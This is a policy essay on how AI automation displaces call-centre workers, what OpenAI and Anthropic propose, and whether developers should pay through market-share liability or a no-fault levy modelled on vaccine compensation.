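A better model would have prevented the patient's injury, but it would not have helped the agent, because the employer bought the model to answer calls without staff. As the model becomes more reliable, an employer needs fewer agents.

The employer also decides what to do with the time the model saves. The Swedish payments company Klarna replaced 700 of its roughly 3,000 customer service agents with chatbots and AI in 2024, according to Carrier Management (2025). It saved money but found that it still needed skilled people for some cases. Fortune (2024) reported that IKEA introduced a chatbot for simple enquiries in 2021 and, instead of cutting jobs, retrained 8,500 customer service workers for tasks such as advising on interior design. The comparison is loose because IKEA's chatbot was much weaker than current models, but it shows that employers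 can respond to automation differently.

Unlike an injury from a defective power tool, replacing workers with AI benefits other people. Customers may pay less or wait less, the employer's costs fall, and the developer earns fees.

For centuries, courts have refused to compensate losses from competition. In 1410 the masters of a grammar school in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school nearby had forced their fees down from 40 pence a quarter to 12. The court accepted that they had lost money but held that they had no claim. If they had won, any established business could have sued newcomers for taking its customers, and parents would have kept paying 40 pence. Employees are in a similar position. American law requires many large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but it doesn't generally entitle anyone to keep a job that a machine can do more cheaply.

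This is a good reason not to let the agent sue the developer for inventing something useful, but it doesn't mean the agent should bear the whole loss. Unemployment insurance already pays people whom nobody has wronged, and a society that gains from a new technology can share those gains with the people it harms.

Much of the loss is also diffuse harm, which is spread over many people and which nobody can trace to one product or act. The call-centre agent's dismissal may be easy to trace, because the employer knows which model it bought. But the agent then looks for work when other call centres are also hiring less, and accepts a lower wage. A school-leaver who would have started at a call centre next year never sees the vacancy. No single model or employer caused those losses, and the school-leaver may not know they lost anything.

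### How much work AI has displaced

The evidence of job losses in call centres has become stronger in 2026. In October, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs published *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, which puts global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of the firm's 70 quarter-end readings, which go back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

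Timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused job losses, and the Philippines, which should be among the first countries to lose jobs to AI, is still adding them. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, has said that customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, 2026). Yet the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), and its trade association counted about 60,000 more workers that year, a rise of roughly 3%. The country's call-centre jobs nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025 (Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, 2026).

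Both sets of figures can be right. Companies may be moving work from expensive countries to cheaper ones while AI reduces the total. In that case, an American agent who lost a job in 2025 might have lost it to a chatbot, to someone in Manila, or to someone in Manila who handles more calls with a chatbot's help. A World Bank report gives some evidence that adoption comes well before job losses. Two-thirds of Philippine firms that export digital services said they were actively implementing AI, but only a quarter had seen a shift in the structure of jobs, according to Manila Bulletin (2025).

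One of the most careful studies, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found no significant effect in any of the occupations and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

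The study's data end in 2024, before companies could buy agents that handle a whole call or complete a day's programming. It is good evidence that the first chatbots changed little in Denmark, but weak evidence about the effects of AI in 2026.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. They compared occupations within the same firms, so a general downturn at a firm can't explain the gap. The gap could still reflect something else that hit those occupations, such as the end of the hiring boom in software after the pandemic. Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, though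 hiring of young workers may have slowed.

Slower hiring is particularly hard to attribute. A dismissed worker can point to a date and an employer, but an economist counting the vacancies that AI prevented has to estimate how many people firms would have hired without it. Reasonable estimates can differ by more than the effect itself. On current evidence, AI has probably left some call-centre workers and young applicants without jobs, but nobody can reliably say how many, let alone which ones.

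### What OpenAI proposes

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, accepts that job losses could be large and proposes that governments respond. Its Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* defends the idea, arguing that wealth will otherwise go to those who "own the robots". But The Decoder noted that OpenAI didn't settle who would pay into the fund.

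The tax proposals are more definite about who would pay. OpenAI expects labour income to shrink as a source of tax revenue, so it wants governments to rely more on taxes on capital gains, corporate profits and "sustained AI-driven returns" (City AM, *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*). It also wants them to explore "taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Investors and profitable companies would pay these taxes, including OpenAI if it becomes profitable. OpenAI wants any increase paired with incentives for firms to keep and retrain workers, similar to existing research credits (CFO Dive), so some of the money would go back to business.

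Taxpayers would fund the safety nets. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the company's own summary, proposes first making existing programmes such as unemployment insurance work properly. According to Quartz, extra cash, training and wage insurance would then start automatically once disruption passed a set threshold, and wind down as the labour market recovered. An automatic trigger is sensible because Congress has often been slow to extend benefits in a recession.

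Tech Policy Press called the document a "policymercial", or marketing copy dressed as policy. It cited a section on helping workers start AI-powered businesses, which gives the government no clear role and would mainly create customers for OpenAI. The criticism is fair for that section but less convincing for the tax proposals, which would cost OpenAI money if a legislature adopted them.

### What Anthropic proposes

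Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says he gives such warnings so that governments and companies can prepare, and he calls lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous". If it happens anyway, he suggests, taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a universal basic income.

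Anthropic (2026) turned these ideas into an Economic Policy Framework with three tiers:

- With unemployment around 5%, the government would expand investment accounts for individuals, partly funded with shares in AI companies, and offer wage insurance, training grants and tax credits to employers that redeploy workers.
- At around 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance, help workers in the hardest-hit industries, and use rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement.
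- Above historical peaks, it would need new revenue. Anthropic lists possible sources, including levies on AI use measured by tokens, computing power or revenue, but says that it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies.

Anthropic acknowledges that its proposed investment accounts would not cushion anyone against job losses in the near term, and that studies of wage insurance, another of its proposals, were less encouraging in Canada and Germany than in the United States.

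The tiers work badly for a harm concentrated in one occupation. American unemployment was 4.3% in June 2026, and nearly three million of the roughly 170 million people in the labour force are customer service representatives. If half of these representatives lost their jobs and none found another, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.8 percentage points, to 5.1%. Help for particular industries belongs to the 10% tier, so the representatives would have to wait until millions of other people had lost their jobs too. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages and other signals, but a separate trigger for each occupation would suit the representatives much better.

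Anthropic also says that AI companies have an obligation to share any "transformative" returns broadly. This goes further than OpenAI's invitation to debate, but the obligation depends on how much developers gain rather than how much workers lose. Competition could push the price of AI so low that employers and their customers take most of the benefit. Developers might then owe very little by this standard, even if they displace many people.

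### The companies' own money

OpenAI's direct commitments under its April plan are small, and the money is for people who develop policy ideas, not for people who have lost work. The company offered fellowships, research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. OpenAI said that by 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and was still choosing whom to fund.

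Anthropic has committed more, pledging $200 million for research trials of promising policies and $150 million for an early-career fellowship programme in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an announcement with the same title as Amodei's essay. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that few details were available at the time. The total is less than 0.04% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation at the time, although a valuation isn't cash. Good trials would be useful because much of the evidence on retraining is discouraging, but neither programme compensates anyone for a lost job.

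In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a far larger sum, 5% of its shares, worth more than $40 billion. Under the plan, other leading developers would do the same. The Decoder described the talks as "conceptual" and said the plan might need an act of Congress. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out a conflict of interest, since the government would own part of a company whose models it might need to keep off the market.

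| Measure | Who would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided | Request to government |
| OpenAI's tax changes | Investors and profitable companies | Request to government |
| Both companies' safety nets | Mostly taxpayers | Request to government |
| Anthropic's possible levy on AI use | AI companies, and probably their customers | Option for extreme unemployment only |
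| OpenAI's 5% stake | OpenAI's shareholders | Early talks in July 2026 |
| OpenAI's grants and credits | OpenAI | Committed |
| Anthropic's $350 million | Anthropic | Committed |

Lobbying disclosures don't show how hard OpenAI and Anthropic press for the taxes they say they would accept, because American companies must name the bills they discuss with officials but not the side they take. Their better-known political efforts concern regulation. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to shield AI companies from state AI laws, and Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stronger AI safeguards.

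Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had privately pitched a government stake to officials well before Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take 50% of the largest AI companies' stock. Altman then told Sanders that he wanted the public to have equity but could not support 50%, according to Fortune (2026). A company that offers 5% is still offering a great deal of money, but it has chosen the form and size of its contribution before any legislature has voted on them.

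Neither stake would do much for the agent in particular. Sanders's office estimated that his fund could pay every American $1,000 a year. Someone whose income had fallen by $20,000 would recover a twentieth of the loss, and a shareholder whose income had doubled would receive the same $1,000.

### Whether only governments can act

Anthropic argues that rules on the pace of automation must cover the whole industry, because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". In its announcement, it adds that voluntary action is no substitute for a government response. Both points are largely right. A developer that refused to sell to call centres would lose the business to a competitor within weeks, and the call-centre workers would still lose their jobs. If the leading developers agreed among themselves to slow down, they might break competition law, and only a government can make every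 company contribute.

But this argument covers only taxation and the pace of sales. A company would hardly lose its market by publishing data. Developers can see which tasks customers hand over, and Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) reported that users were increasingly delegating whole tasks to Claude instead of working through them together. OpenAI has also analysed its own usage data, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. These records can't show who lost a job, but a statistical agency that could match them with payroll records might find out whether call centres that automate more also dismiss more people. Anthropic supports reporting requirements that would apply to itself, and it could provide much of this information before any law required it.

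Developers also have some choice over what they automate, because they decide which products to build, what to advertise and whom their sales staff help. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to help customers do more with their existing workforce. This could save jobs, since a tool that lets 100 agents handle 15% more calls might instead let 87 agents handle as many calls as before. Anthropic deserves credit for trying, but there is less reason to be confident that this protects jobs, because customers make the final decision and outsiders can't check how often Anthropic's advice changes it.

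AI developers can also pay for transition without a law requiring it. Anthropic has agreed to cover increases in electricity prices caused by its data centres. Those increases are spread over many households and involve no defect or carelessness. Amodei says AI companies should do this. Higher electricity bills are easier to measure than displaced work and probably involve smaller sums, but the pledge shows that Anthropic doesn't treat every diffuse economic loss as a matter for government alone.

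A developer worried about its competitors could promise to pay 0.5% of its revenue into an independent transition fund once companies with, say, two-thirds of the market have promised the same. No company would then bear the cost alone. Such a fund would be weaker than a tax, because a company could refuse to join, but it would be better than nothing while Congress debates the tax.

### Dividing the loss by market share

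Suppose that 10,000 agents lose $20,000 each after their employers adopt AI. The total loss is $200 million. Three developers supply the models, with market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. If each paid according to its share, they would owe $100 million, $60 million and $40 million. (All these figures are invented.)

A court has divided liability in this way before. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell had developed a tumour that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, many to the same formula, and after so many years Sindell could not establish which of them had made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California let her sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could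 not have made the pills. The court reasoned that negligent manufacturers should bear the cost rather than an innocent plaintiff.

*Sindell* helps plaintiffs who can't identify which company made the product that harmed them. The call-centre agents rarely have that problem, because a call centre knows whose model it uses. They have no legal wrong to sue over, since the models in the example worked as promised, and *Sindell* doesn't remove the need for one. Sindell herself still had to prove that DES had caused her tumour and that the companies were at fault for selling it without proper tests or warnings.

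The size of the loss is uncertain too. If 4,000 of the agents would have lost their jobs anyway because their employers were moving work abroad, AI caused only $120 million of the losses, and the developers' shares would be $60 million, $36 million and $24 million. A court could use the rule in *Sindell* to divide either total, but the rule wouldn't help it determine which total is right. With DES, a court could at least check whether a patient had the kind of tumour the drug causes, but a job lost to AI has no similar feature to distinguish it from one lost to a recession.

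Market shares are also a poor measure of how much each developer contributed to the job losses. DES pills were interchangeable, so a company with 30% of sales had probably caused about 30% of the injuries. But the developer with half the AI market might sell mostly to programmers, while the smallest supplies most call centres. Finally, the employers could have retrained people, as IKEA did, but chose to dismiss them and kept much of the saving. Charging developers for the whole loss would let the employers keep that money.

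### A levy without fault

A levy avoids most of these objections because it isn't damages. Suppose the three developers have combined revenue of $40 billion, divided 50/30/20, and a legislature charges 0.5% to fund a transition programme. They would pay $100 million, $60 million and $40 million, the same as before. But nobody would have to prove that a model was defective, that a particular developer had caused a particular dismissal, or that AI had destroyed 10,000 jobs rather than 6,000. The legislature would only have to decide how much help to fund and who should contribute.

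The United States already finances compensation for vaccine injuries in a similar way. In the 1980s lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine market, and Congress responded with a no-fault fund. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against, so the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. An injured person files a claim against the government and doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the time listed there, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it.

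Even this fund requires a link between one person's injury and one vaccine. A programme for displaced workers would need its own version of the table, perhaps a list of occupations in which employment had fallen sharply as AI use rose. Anyone dismissed from a listed occupation would qualify without having to prove why they were dismissed.

Vaccine makers also received protection from lawsuits in return. Injured people must first claim from the fund, and the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the law bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design. AI developers might ask for a similar bargain, but they would have little to offer in exchange, because workers can't currently sue them for lost jobs. A legislature could impose the levy without granting immunity. It would be a mistake to give up claims like the Raines', which concerns a death, in return for money for call-centre agents.

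A levy also has drawbacks. Developers would probably pass part of it on to customers, so a student or a charity would help pay for job losses they didn't cause. Taxing only customer service uses would be fairer. But if those uses brought in $2 billion of the $40 billion in revenue, the rate would have to be 10% to raise the same sum, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe their chatbots as something else. Anthropic acknowledges this trade-off between simple levies and precise ones. A levy on developers' revenue would also miss an employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. To reach that employer, the government would have to tax it directly or tax the computing power instead.

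### Getting the money to the workers

Raising $200 million would not ensure that the agents received it. Trade adjustment assistance, the American programme for workers who lost jobs to imports, is a discouraging precedent. Congress created it in 1962 and financed it mostly from general taxes, so importers paid no special share. At first workers had to show that tariff cuts had led to the imports and that the imports were the main cause of their job losses. No group met this test until 1969. Congress relaxed the rules in 1974, but the Labor Department still had to certify that imports had contributed importantly to the layoffs. The programme stopped accepting new groups in 2022.

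In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured how much of this help reached the places that needed it. They compared 722 American local labour markets that faced different levels of competition from Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, annual household income from wages fell by about $549 per adult. Total government payments rose by about $58 per person, of which 23 cents was trade adjustment assistance and about $8 was disability insurance. Many people who lost work to imports seem to have ended up on disability insurance, which is meant for people too ill to work.

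The economist Benjamin Hyman (2018) found that workers who qualified for the help earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers who didn't. To compare the two groups, he used the fact that some Labor Department investigators approved more applications than others. The programme's main weakness was therefore that it reached too few workers, partly because it required proof of what had caused their job losses.

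Requiring the same proof of cause would do more damage with AI than with imports, which pass through customs and leave a record. If a fund paid all 10,000 agents in the example, $80 million of the $200 million would go to the 4,000 whom AI had not displaced. That is a large error, but the money would still go to people who had lost their jobs. A fund that made each agent prove the cause would avoid that error, but it would probably also turn away many of the 6,000 whom AI had displaced.
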